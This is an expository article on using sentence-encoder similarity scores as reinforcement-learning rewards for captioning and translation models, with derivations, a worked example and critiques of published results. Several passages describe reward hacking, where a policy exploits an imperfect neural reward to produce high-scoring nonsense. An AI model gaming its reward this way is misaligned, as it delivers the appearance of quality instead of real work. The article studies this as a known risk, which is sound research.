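# Sentence-similarity encoders as rewards for training text generators

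## How a similarity score can serve as a reward

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns sentences into vectors, with similar meanings getting nearby vectors. Since 2019, researchers have used such encoders to train text generators by reinforcement learning. The generator produces a sentence, the encoder measures how close its meaning is to that of a human-written sentence for the same input, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The encoder is usually frozen, meaning its parameters do not change while the generator trains.

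The older way to score an output is to count the words it shares with the human text. This takes little compute and is easy to check, but it gives good paraphrases low scores. A similarity score is meant to fix this by comparing meaning. However, it relies on a second neural network that makes its own errors, and training the generator to maximise the score will also favour outputs that this network scores too high.

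### What ordinary training leaves out

Conditional text generation means producing a sequence of words for a given input: a translation of a foreign sentence, a caption for an image, a summary of an article. The generator works from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every word or word piece (a token) in its vocabulary, and one of these becomes the next word. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the generator is a *policy* with parameters $\theta$. The probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is the product of the single steps:

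$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Maximum-likelihood training uses a human-written output for the input $x$, called the *reference* $y^*$. It adjusts $\theta$ to make each reference word probable given $x$ and the reference words before it, by minimising $-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$. This works well enough that nearly everyone starts with it, but *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described two faults in it.

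One problem is called exposure bias. During training, the policy always predicts the next word given the preceding words of the reference text, but in use it relies on its own earlier words, which may be wrong. It then has to continue from sequences that never occurred in training, and its errors accumulate.

The other fault is that the loss scores each word against a single wording. Suppose the reference is "The city council rejected the plan". After "The city council", the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to "rejected", so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "turned" (as in "turned down") or to "approved".

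Feeding the policy some of its own words during training does not remove the second fault. Ranzato and colleagues gave the example of the reference "I took a long walk" and a policy that has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the loss now trains the policy to produce "walk" a second time.

### Why the reward needs no derivative

The alternative is to sample whole outputs from the policy and score those. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, set this out as a decision process: the state is the input plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives once, at the end. Training then maximises the expected reward,

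$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y, y^*)$$

For any particular sentence $y$ the reward $r(y, y^*)$ is a fixed number. Changing $\theta$ changes how often the sentence comes up and leaves its score alone, so the derivative falls on the probabilities only. With the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ this gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y,y^*)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\, r(y,y^*)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

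This is the *policy gradient*, and the algorithm that estimates it from samples is called REINFORCE. The last expression contains no derivative of $r$, so the score can come from any source. One can sample a sentence, score it, and multiply the score by the gradient of the sentence's log-probability, which ordinary backpropagation computes.

This detour is needed even though the encoder is differentiable, because the generator's choice of each word is discrete. A small change in $\theta$ does not turn "approved" into a slightly different word that the encoder could respond to. The encoder is therefore left out of the gradient computation and only has to return a number, as a word-counting formula does.

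As it stands the estimate is very noisy. If every reward is positive, as cosine scores of related sentences tend to be, then every sampled sentence gets a push upwards, and the better ones win only on average over many samples. The cure is to subtract a baseline $b$ and use $(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, included the short proof that this does no harm as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output:

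$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The expected gradient stays the same and its variance can fall. The difference $r - b$ is the *advantage* of the output.

Rennie and colleagues also wrote out the gradient of the loss at a single word. With respect to $s_t$, the vector of raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities at step $t$, the gradient is $(r-b)(p_\theta(\cdot) - 1_{y_t})$, where $1_{y_t}$ is 1 for the sampled word and 0 elsewhere. When the advantage $r-b$ is positive, training raises the sampled word's score and lowers all the others. This factor is the same for every word of the sentence, so training rewards or punishes "the" as much as the verb.

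The starting policy also matters, because a random one would almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, so even ten-word sentences allow $10^{40}$ sequences. They therefore started with a policy trained by ordinary maximum likelihood and let reward training change it from there.

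### Where the baseline comes from

The methods that recur in this field differ mostly in what they compare an output with.

*Self-critical training*, the method of Rennie and colleagues, uses the policy's own greedy output $\hat{y}$, the one that results from taking the most probable word at each step:

$$A(y) = r(y, y^*) - r(\hat{y}, y^*)$$

A sample gains probability only if it scores higher than the output the system would currently produce in use. This requires one more pass through the policy but no second network to predict rewards. The experiments used CIDEr, a word-overlap score for image captions, as the reward, and the best result on the public captioning leaderboard rose from 104.9 to 114.7. Scores not used in training improved less. In one comparison with maximum-likelihood training, CIDEr rose 17%, from 90.9 to 106.3, while METEOR, another overlap score, rose 6%, from 24.1 to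 25.5. This is about what one should expect from training on a metric, and it is a reason to distrust any result that a paper reports only on the metric it used as the reward.

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy baseline with a different one and reported better performance without extra computation. A common choice today is to sample several outputs for the same input and compare each output's reward with the average reward of the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method under the name "leave one out".

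*Minimum risk training* comes from machine translation and starts from costs instead of rewards. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, defined the risk as the expected cost $\Delta(y, y^*)$ under the model. No one can sum over all possible translations, so they drew a small set $S$ of candidates and rescaled the probabilities within it:

$$\tilde{R}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\,\Delta(y,y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

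The exponent $\alpha$ controls how sharply $Q$ favours the more likely candidates. Their small example has three candidates with costs of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

Differentiating the formula gives $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_Q\left[(\Delta(y) - \bar\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average cost under $Q$. This is the policy gradient again, with a baseline computed from the candidate set. Shen and colleagues found that about 100 samples were enough and included the reference among the candidates. As with the policy gradient, the cost does not have to be differentiable, and *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) concludes that automatic translation metrics can therefore serve directly as the training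 loss.

*GRPO*, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the version in current use for large language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper form of PPO, an earlier algorithm that trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, just to predict rewards. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for one prompt and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

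Every token of output $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. The policy then maximises, averaged over tokens and outputs,

$$\min\left(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio much more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in one round. The last term is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the starting model. This reference model is unrelated to the reference text. DeepSeekMath used 64 outputs per question and a $\beta$ of 0.04.

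Most work with GRPO uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If all answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so the advantages are zero and the group contributes only its KL term. A small constant added to the standard deviation keeps the division stable. Similarity scores almost never tie exactly, so nearly every group yields some gradient from the reward, even when the differences between scores are meaningless.

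### Counting words and comparing vectors

BLEU and ROUGE are two frequently used overlap scores. BLEU comes from machine translation. For n = 1 to 4, it computes the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, $e^{1-|y^*|/|y|}$, when the output is shorter than the reference. ROUGE is the family of scores usually used for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of this subsequence by the output's length to get precision and by the reference's length to get recall. The usual score is the F-measure, a mean of the two.

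The learned alternative runs output and reference through an encoder $g$ and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(g(y), g(y^*)) = \frac{g(y)\cdot g(y^*)}{\|g(y)\|\,\|g(y^*)\|}$$

The similarity score lies between −1 and 1, and an exact copy of the reference gets 1. Researchers test how well an encoder scores similarity using *semantic textual similarity* (STS), a task with human-rated datasets. *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019) describes the aim of STS as producing scores that correlate with human judgments of how similar two sentences are in meaning. Minimum risk training can use one minus such a score as the cost.

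The reward can also be a learned similarity score instead of a cosine. In *Using Semantic Similarity as Reward for Reinforcement Learning in Sentence Generation*, Yasui, Tsuruoka and Nagata (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language encoder, on semantic textual similarity (STS) ratings and used its similarity estimates as the reward for a translation model. The model had a higher BLEU score than their baseline, although they did not train it on BLEU.

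### One gradient step on the council's vote

Suppose the reference is "The city council rejected the plan". The candidate "The council turned down the proposal" has the right meaning but shares only three of its six words with the reference, while "The city council approved the plan" has the opposite meaning and shares five of six.

ROUGE-L gives the paraphrase 3/6, or 0.50, and the opposite 5/6, or 0.83. Plain BLEU gives both zero, because neither contains a run of four words from the reference and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. The usual fix is to add 1 to the counts for all runs longer than a single word, which gives the paraphrase 0.25 and the opposite 0.49. For the similarity reward, this example uses invented encoder scores of 0.90 for the paraphrase and 0.70 for the opposite.

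Suppose the policy chooses between only these two sentences and their raw scores are equal, so each has a probability of 0.5. Each sentence is sampled once, the baseline is the mean of their two rewards, and the step size is 1. Under ROUGE-L, the baseline is 0.67 and the paraphrase has an advantage of −0.17. Its raw score falls by half that amount, 0.083, and the raw score of the opposite rises by the same amount. The softmax function then gives the paraphrase a probability of 0.458. The last column of the table shows the result of the same step with GRPO's advantage. On the first step, the ratio $\rho$ is 1 and the policy still equals its starting model, so neither clipping nor the KL penalty has any effect.

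| Reward | Paraphrase | Opposite | Probability of the paraphrase after a plain step | After a GRPO step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.458 | 0.269 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.471 | 0.269 |
| Similarity (invented) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.731 |

Training with either overlap reward pushes the policy toward reporting the wrong vote. Minimum risk training with these two candidates and $\alpha = 1$ gives exactly the plain step. Self-critical training moves the policy in the same direction. If the greedy output states the opposite and the sample is the paraphrase, the advantage is −0.33 under ROUGE-L and +0.20 under the similarity reward.

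The GRPO column depends only on which candidate scored higher, because dividing by the standard deviation of two values always leaves +1 and −1. A real encoder might well score "approved" above "turned down", since sentences that differ only in an antonym or a "not" often get similar vectors. In a group of two, an encoder that made this mistake by 0.01 would move the policy as far as ROUGE-L does with its margin of 0.33.

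### What changes when the reward is a network

The practical case for a learned reward is that it can give partial credit to an output that is close in meaning to the reference but worded differently. Wieting and colleagues criticised BLEU on two grounds. It gives no credit for a synonym, so training cannot move towards the reference through intermediate versions that are nearly right. It also often gives many different candidates the same score, as with the two zeros above. A continuous score separates these candidates, but whether it ranks them correctly is an empirical question that depends on the encoder.

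Anyone can redo the BLEU calculation for the council example on paper and see which words lowered the score, but an encoder's score can't be checked this way. If the paraphrase received a cosine of 0.90, nobody could tell from the vectors whether "proposal" or the missing "city" had lowered it. The encoder also depends on its training data, unlike a counting formula. If its training pairs contained few medical reports or legal clauses, its distances between such sentences may be close to arbitrary, and nobody could tell this from the score.

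The computation needed to score outputs matters less than it used to, but it is not zero. DeepSeekMath trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 outputs each, so one pass through the data produces over nine million outputs to score. A counting formula can score these on an ordinary processor. An encoder needs a forward pass for every output, though it can process each reference once and store the vector.

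Exploitation is the more serious worry. Overlap scores also have loopholes, one of which BLEU's brevity penalty exists to close. But a BLEU of 1 requires text very close to the reference, whereas a cosine near 1 only requires a string whose vector points in nearly the same direction, and that string may be unreadable. Ramamurthy and colleagues warned that with imperfect neural metrics it is easy to find nonsense that scores highly. In their experiment with film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the reward, training without a KL penalty easily reached high reward, but the text became less natural as measured by a separate language model. When the measured reward keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, it is called *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking.

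The standard defence is the KL penalty, which many older methods subtract from the reward and GRPO places in the loss. Lambert observes that the penalty has become less common as the field moved to rewards that check for a correct answer, and that many such training runs turn it off. Dropping it seems reasonable with those rewards, but much less so with an encoder. As a second defence, DeepSeekMath also tried continuing to train the reward model on new outputs from the policy. A frozen encoder can't be updated this way, so any blind spots it has remain throughout training.

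### Similarity, quality and preference

Papers tend to group all learned rewards under one heading, such as "model-based", which hides a difference in what the models learned to predict.

A frozen similarity encoder compares an output with a reference. It is trained on sentences that do or do not mean the same thing, without any judgments of writing quality. A clumsy sentence with the right content can therefore score close to 1, and an output that is better than the reference loses reward for differing from it. A scorer fine-tuned on STS, like that of Yasui and colleagues, has the same limitation, because people rated its training data for closeness of meaning.

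Some metrics also take a reference but are trained to predict the grades people gave to actual outputs. Examples are BLEURT, a translation metric, and PrefBERT, from *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025). In PrefBERT, a small encoder reads the reference and output together as one string, and a final layer predicts the human grade $s$ between 1 and 5, rescaled to $(s-1)/4$. Training minimises the squared error.

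A reward model trained on human preferences usually has no reference at all. Its input is the prompt $x$ and an output, and its data are pairs in which people chose one output $y_c$ over another $y_r$. As Lambert explains, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. One could add 5 to every score without changing the loss, so a single score has no meaning by itself, which is no trouble for a method that subtracts a baseline anyway. Such a model can rank an output above anything a human wrote for that prompt. It can also reward length or a confident tone if the people who made the choices did.

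Li and colleagues compared PrefBERT and a preference reward model with two reference-matching scores, ROUGE-L and BERTScore, as rewards for GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to give long answers to open questions and had GPT-4 grade the results from 1 to 5. The larger model's grade was 3.59 before this training, 3.98 after training with PrefBERT and 3.99 with the preference reward model. PrefBERT has only 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 examples, while the preference reward model has 3 billion and learned from 80,000. The grade fell to 3.37 with ROUGE-L and to 3.49 with BERTScore, which matches the two texts token by token through their embeddings. The smaller model's grade fell further with these two rewards, from 3.21 to 2.62 and 2.47 respectively.

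So in this setting, training towards the reference was worse than no training. This is evidence against similarity rewards, but it doesn't settle much about sentence encoders, because BERTScore compares tokens rather than whole sentences, and the reference answers averaged 185 words, a length at which one human answer is only one of very many good ones. The grades may also be biased, since Li and colleagues note that GPT-4 favours long answers and that the preference reward model produced wordy ones. The references may also be part of the problem. Ordinary supervised training on them gave the 3-billion-parameter model a grade of 2.59, lower than training with any of the rewards did. If copying the human answers lowers a model's grade, then rewarding resemblance to them has a disadvantage that no encoder can remove.

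## Image captions rewarded by InferSent and Skip-Thought (2019)

Image captions suit a similarity reward better than long answers do. A caption is one short sentence, the picture determines most of its content, and the standard datasets contain about five human captions for each image. *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation* (O'Neill and Bollegala, 2019) prints the five human captions for a photograph of a traffic jam, including "A section of traffic coming to a stop at an intersection" and "A busy intersection filled with cars in asia". These two describe the same scene but share only the words "a" and "intersection", so a word-overlap reward would give either one a low score when compared with the other.

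O'Neill and Bollegala trained captioning models with rewards from two frozen sentence encoders, InferSent and Skip-Thought, and compared them with models trained on BLEU and ROUGE-L. The "transfer" in the paper's title refers to using the reward to pass on to the captioning model what the encoder learned about comparing sentences from other data. They ruled out BERT-type encoders, which Yasui and colleagues used the same year, because such a network usually had more parameters than the whole captioning system.

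*Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Image Captioning with Embedding Reward* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2017) had already used an embedding reward for captions. It trained a network to place images and captions in one vector space, where an image should lie closer to its own caption than to the captions of other images. The reward for a generated caption was the cosine between its vector and the image's vector. Later work used CLIP, a much larger image-text encoder, in the same way. On MSCOCO, the standard captioning dataset, CIDEr rose from 87.2 with supervised training to 93.7. Most of this gain came from a change in decoding, in which a second network predicted the final reward while the policy chose its words. This change alone raised CIDEr to 91.6, and reinforcement learning added the other 2.1 points.

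Unlike Ren and colleagues, who compared a generated caption with the image, O'Neill and Bollegala compared it with a human-written caption of that image. Their method needs no image-text network and works with any encoder that can compare two sentences.

### The captioning model and its critic

The policy turns the image into a vector using ResNet-152, a network trained to classify photographs, whose weights stay fixed. An LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one word to the next, receives this vector and the embedding of the previous word, and outputs a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The LSTM has two layers of 512 units.

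The baseline comes from a *critic*, another network that looks at an unfinished caption and predicts the reward of the finished one. If $s_t$ stands for the image and the first $t$ words, $V(s_t)$ for the critic's prediction and $r$ for the reward of the complete caption, the advantage of the next word is

$$A_{t+1} = r - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a caption gets a reward of 0.80, and the critic predicted 0.60 after "A group of" and 0.85 after "A group of cars". Then "cars" has an advantage of +0.20 and the word after it has an advantage of −0.05. Self-critical training would give both words the same advantage.

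Zhang, Sung and colleagues introduced this design in *Actor-Critic Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2017), using it with word-overlap scores. Their critic reached a CIDEr of 116.2, compared with 114.0 for self-critical training on the same image features. In 2020, *A Novel Actor Dual-Critic Model for Remote Sensing Image Captioning* included similarity in the advantage, as a weighted difference of cosines, and added a second critic meant to turn captions back into images.

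Like the policy, the critic needs a good starting point, because it learns almost nothing from random captions with very low rewards, as Zhang and colleagues explain. O'Neill and Bollegala therefore trained the policy on human captions for 5 epochs (passes through the data) and pretrained the critic for 7. They then trained the critic on captions sampled from the fixed policy before training the two together. For the critic's loss, they replaced the usual squared error with a KL divergence between predicted and observed rewards, because it worked better. This is unrelated to the KL penalty of later methods, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Their training objective has no such term.

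### How the two encoders learned to compare sentences

InferSent learned from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) trained it on SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 English sentence pairs labelled by people as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The same encoder, a bidirectional LSTM, reads each sentence separately and keeps the largest value at any word for each dimension of the vector. A classifier then predicts the label from the two vectors and their element-wise product and absolute difference. The encoder and classifier are trained together, so the vectors must contain information that distinguishes a contradiction from an entailment.

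This trains InferSent to separate "The city council rejected the plan" from "The city council approved the plan", since the two contradict each other, but it may not do so reliably. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that whether InferSent learns the right sentence structure depends largely on its training data. Conneau and colleagues note that SNLI contains mostly captions. This makes InferSent a natural choice for captioning, but it also makes success here weak evidence for other kinds of text.

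Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, trained the Skip-Thought encoder without labels on 74 million sentences from about 11,000 books. The encoder turns a sentence into a vector, and two decoders use that vector to predict the sentences before and after it. Sentences that tend to appear in similar contexts therefore get similar vectors. "Approved" and "rejected" could easily appear in the same place in a story, so this training does less to distinguish them.

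O'Neill and Bollegala did not use the plain cosine as their reward. They put a scoring layer on top of the encoder, and for InferSent they describe tuning on the STS data of 2017, in which people had rated sentence pairs from 0 to 5. Written out for a generated caption with vector $h_1$ and a reference with vector $h_2$, the score is

$$r = \sigma\left(w_1 \cdot h_1 + w_2 \cdot h_2 + w_3 \cdot |h_1 - h_2| + w_4 \cdot (h_1 \odot h_2) + b\right)$$

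where $\odot$ is the element-wise product, the $w$ are learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Encoder and layer then stay frozen while the captioning model trains.

A trained layer on top of the encoder probably matters more than the choice of encoder. Conneau and colleagues found that plain cosines correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.68 for InferSent and only 0.29 for Skip-Thought. With a trained layer, on a dataset of sentences from image and video descriptions, the correlations were 0.885 and 0.858. Errors remain even with this layer. Kiros and colleagues report that their model gave 4.4 out of 5 to the pair "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle", while people gave it 2.6.

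The formula also has a weakness that a cosine doesn't, because its term $w_1 \cdot h_1$ depends only on the generated caption. The policy can increase this term by producing captions with whatever features went along with high ratings in the STS data, without coming any closer to the reference. An exact copy of the reference need not get the highest score either, because setting $h_1 = h_2$ only makes the difference term zero. Kiros and colleagues avoided the first problem in their own layer by using only the product and the difference. O'Neill and Bollegala report no test of how much their models gained from the caption-only term.

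### Rewards for unfinished captions

O'Neill and Bollegala argued that, besides giving partial credit, an encoder can score an unfinished caption because it learned from sentence pairs of unequal length. The policy could then receive a reward after each word, which would make it easier to work out which words helped.

The standard way to do this is to reward each word with the change it makes to the score. If $R(y_{1:t})$ is the score of the first $t$ words, then

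$$r_t = R(y_{1:t}) - R(y_{1:t-1}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = R(y_{1:T}) - R(y_{1:0})$$

When the word rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the final score minus the score of the empty caption. The empty caption's score is the same whichever caption is generated, so the caption with the highest total reward also has the highest final score. For example, if the empty caption scores 0 and the successive prefixes of "Cars at an intersection" have invented scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.85, the four words receive rewards of 0.50, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.35, which add up to 0.85.

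The subtraction is needed to keep the policy from learning to write needlessly long captions. If the reward were the sum of the prefix scores, this caption would get 2.37. A fifth word that lowered the score to 0.80 would make the caption worse but raise the total to 3.17.

Whether such rewards change the training depends on a parameter called $\lambda$, which sets how far the method relies on actual rewards and how far on the critic's predictions. Let $G^{(n)}$ be the sum of the next $n$ rewards plus the critic's prediction for the state reached after them. The estimate of a word's value is

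$$Q^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \lambda^{n-1} G^{(n)}$$

(Zhang et al. and O'Neill and Bollegala both print this without the factor $\lambda^{n-1}$.) At $\lambda = 0$, only the reward for the next word and the critic's prediction after it count. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the weight shifts entirely to the actual rewards through the end of the caption.

O'Neill and Bollegala used $\lambda = 1$ throughout because captions have fewer than 30 words. At this setting, the rewards from word $t$ onwards add up to $R(y_{1:T}) - R(y_{1:t-1})$. The second term depends only on words the policy has already chosen, so it acts as a baseline for word $t$. It can reduce noise in the gradient, as the critic already does, but it does not change the expected gradient. O'Neill and Bollegala therefore in effect trained with a whole-sentence return, and did not test the advantage they claimed for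 prefix scores.

Rewards can also be computed from prefix scores without an encoder. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) had already used differences between successive prefix scores as rewards when they trained a German-English translation model on BLEU. Their critic learned from one reward at a time plus its own next prediction, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, so an overlap score does not require $\lambda = 1$. An encoder's prefix scores probably wouldn't be very useful anyway, because nearly all the sentences in its training pairs are complete. Its training therefore provides little basis for scoring a fragment such as "A group of cars near a".

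### What a continuous reward adds

O'Neill and Bollegala also describe the reward as "continuous everywhere". This is true of the formula, but the policy still chooses whole words, so no gradient passes from the encoder back to the policy.

An encoder reward has the benefit of being finer-grained than BLEU, giving almost every caption a different score. A seven-word caption contains four sequences of four words, so the share that BLEU matches in the references can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, and for short captions it is often 0.

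### Results on MSCOCO

Besides the usual overlap scores, O'Neill and Bollegala evaluated their models with two measures based on word embeddings. One starts from *Word Mover's Distance*, which is the smallest total distance that the words of one text have to travel in embedding space to turn into the words of the other:

$$\mathrm{WMD}(y, y^*) = \min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\lVert e_i - e^*_j \rVert$$

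Here $e_i$ and $e^*_j$ are the embeddings of the words in the two texts, and $T_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from word $i$ to word $j$. The word weights in each text sum to 1, and all of the weight has to move. O'Neill and Bollegala converted the distance into a similarity. They also used this similarity on its own as a reward, which is a useful control because it uses word embeddings but no sentence encoder. Their other measure, a sliding cosine, compares the embeddings of words at nearby positions in the two captions and gives less weight to pairs that are further apart.

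The table shows their test results. All six models have the same architecture, and the first had only supervised training.

| Training | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | CIDEr | METEOR | Word Mover's similarity | Sliding cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 23.67 | 50.28 | 84.03 | 23.45 | 71.46 | 70.55 |
| BLEU reward | 34.57 | 52.01 | 93.41 | 25.27 | 73.09 | 71.86 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 31.09 | 55.25 | 95.51 | 25.54 | 72.65 | 72.10 |
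| Word Mover's reward | 30.09 | 52.05 | 98.46 | 27.09 | 78.42 | 78.72 |
| InferSent reward | 31.24 | 54.25 | 105.68 | 27.18 | 80.26 | 82.58 |
| Skip-Thought reward | 28.59 | 52.71 | 105.08 | 27.20 | 80.21 | 80.63 |

Training with the InferSent reward instead of BLEU raised Word Mover's similarity by 7.17 points and sliding cosine by 10.72. The abstract gives these gains as 6.97 and 10.48. The 10.48 figure is InferSent's gap to the ROUGE-L model, and 6.97 matches none of InferSent's gaps in the table.

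With the InferSent reward, BLEU-4 was 3.33 points lower than with the BLEU reward but 7.57 points higher than after supervised training. BLEU-1, which counts single words, was slightly higher with InferSent than with the BLEU reward (75.02 against 74.17), while BLEU-2, which also counts word pairs, was lower (57.16 against 61.72). So the InferSent model matched about as many words in the human captions, but fewer word pairs.

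Some details of the evaluation are unclear. The printed formula for Word Mover's similarity ends in a sigmoid, which caps the score at 73.1 if the similarity inside it is at most 1, yet several models score around 80. The printed brevity penalty lowers the scores of long captions instead of short ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that the captions of MSCOCO's official test set are not public, so it is unclear which images the test scores refer to. Scores should still be comparable across models if the same code scored every model on the same images, but the absolute values mean little.

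### Evaluating with a relative of the reward

O'Neill and Bollegala write that their encoders' largest advantage over BLEU and ROUGE-L appears on the embedding measures. In raw points, the gain in CIDEr, 12.27, is larger than the gain on either embedding measure, but the scales differ. It is fairer to compare improvements over supervised training with those achieved by the BLEU reward. InferSent's improvement was 5.4 times that of BLEU in Word Mover's similarity and 9.2 times in sliding cosine, but only 2.3 times in CIDEr and 2.0 times in METEOR. Their claim holds by this standard, which is a reason for caution.

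The reward and the two embedding measures are likely to share mistakes, because all of them favour captions whose words lie close to those of the reference. InferSent takes pretrained word embeddings as input, and the measures compare word embeddings directly. In the council example, Word Mover's Distance has to move only one word of six to turn "approved" into "rejected", and probably not very far, because opposites occur in similar contexts. Turning the correct paraphrase into the reference means moving three words. The measure would almost certainly score the opposite higher than the paraphrase, as ROUGE-L does. If an encoder made the same mistake and the policy learned to exploit it, Word Mover's similarity would not reveal the problem and could even rise.

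The table suggests that the InferSent reward and Word Mover's similarity are closely related. The model trained with InferSent scored 80.26 in Word Mover's similarity, while the model trained on that measure scored 78.42. Perhaps the sentence encoder gives the policy an easier signal to learn from. The 78.42 is not independent evidence of good captions, because that model was trained to raise this score, and the InferSent model's 80.26 deserves only a little more trust.

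CIDEr and METEOR are better evidence, since none of the six models trained on them and both mainly count matching words. CIDEr gives more weight to rare words and phrases, and METEOR also accepts synonyms. On CIDEr, both encoder rewards beat both overlap rewards by about 10 points or more and the Word Mover's reward by about 7, so the sentence encoder seems to have contributed something that word embeddings alone did not. On METEOR, the lead over the Word Mover's reward is only about 0.1. Skip-Thought did practically as well as InferSent on both scores, which fits the suspicion that the scoring layer is responsible for much of the improvement.

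CIDEr was a common reward for captioning at the time, and Rennie and colleagues had reached 106.3 by training on it, slightly more than InferSent's 105.68. O'Neill and Bollegala did not train their own model on CIDEr, so their experiments show that an encoder can beat BLEU and ROUGE-L as a reward, but not whether it can beat CIDEr. They also report no human evaluation, which is a serious gap because part of their case against BLEU and ROUGE-L was that these scores agree poorly with human judgment.

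### Flickr30k and a look at the captions

On Flickr30k, a smaller dataset of about 30,000 images, the InferSent reward again did better than BLEU on the embedding measures, with 77.01 against 72.70 in Word Mover's similarity and 69.16 against 66.10 in sliding cosine. BLEU-4 was lower, at 28.70 against 30.79. ROUGE-L fell to 29.29, below even the 31.46 of supervised training, and to 25.36 with Skip-Thought. O'Neill and Bollegala attribute the lower overlap to freer wording, which may be right. But they give no CIDEr or METEOR scores for this dataset, so the only improvements over BLEU are on measures related to the reward itself, and the Flickr30k results add very little to the case for it.

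The paper argues that the encoder rewards lead to more diverse captions, but it doesn't measure diversity. It also argues that the encoder gives a lower reward when the human caption is faulty, as in "a cars driving on the highway". This claim is hard to follow, because the reward measures closeness to the human caption, mistakes included, and the formula has no separate term for errors in that caption.

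For the traffic photograph, the model trained on BLEU produced "A group of cars at an intersection." The Skip-Thought model produced "A group of cars near a busy intersection road" and the InferSent model "A picture of cars stopping near the traffic intersection". The last two include more details from the human captions, such as the busy street and the stopping cars. They are also clumsier English than the BLEU caption. One might expect clumsier English from a reward trained to capture meaning and not style, but a single photograph is far too little evidence to establish this.

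## Translations rewarded by SimiLe (2019)

Also in 2019, Wieting and colleagues tried a similarity reward called SimiLe on machine translation from Czech, German, Russian and Turkish into English. They had people rate the output, which O'Neill and Bollegala had not done with their captions.

Earlier results gave little reason to expect that a rival to BLEU would work. In shared tasks in 2011, 2015 and 2016, researchers tuned a fixed translation system on metrics they chose. Nearly all metrics did about equally well in 2011, and BLEU remained a strong choice in the later rounds. Shen and colleagues then found that neural translation models trained on BLEU scored best, even on other metrics.

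### An encoder that only averages

The encoder splits a sentence into subword units from a vocabulary of 30,000, looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each unit, and averages these vectors. The similarity score, SIM, is the cosine between the averages for two sentences.

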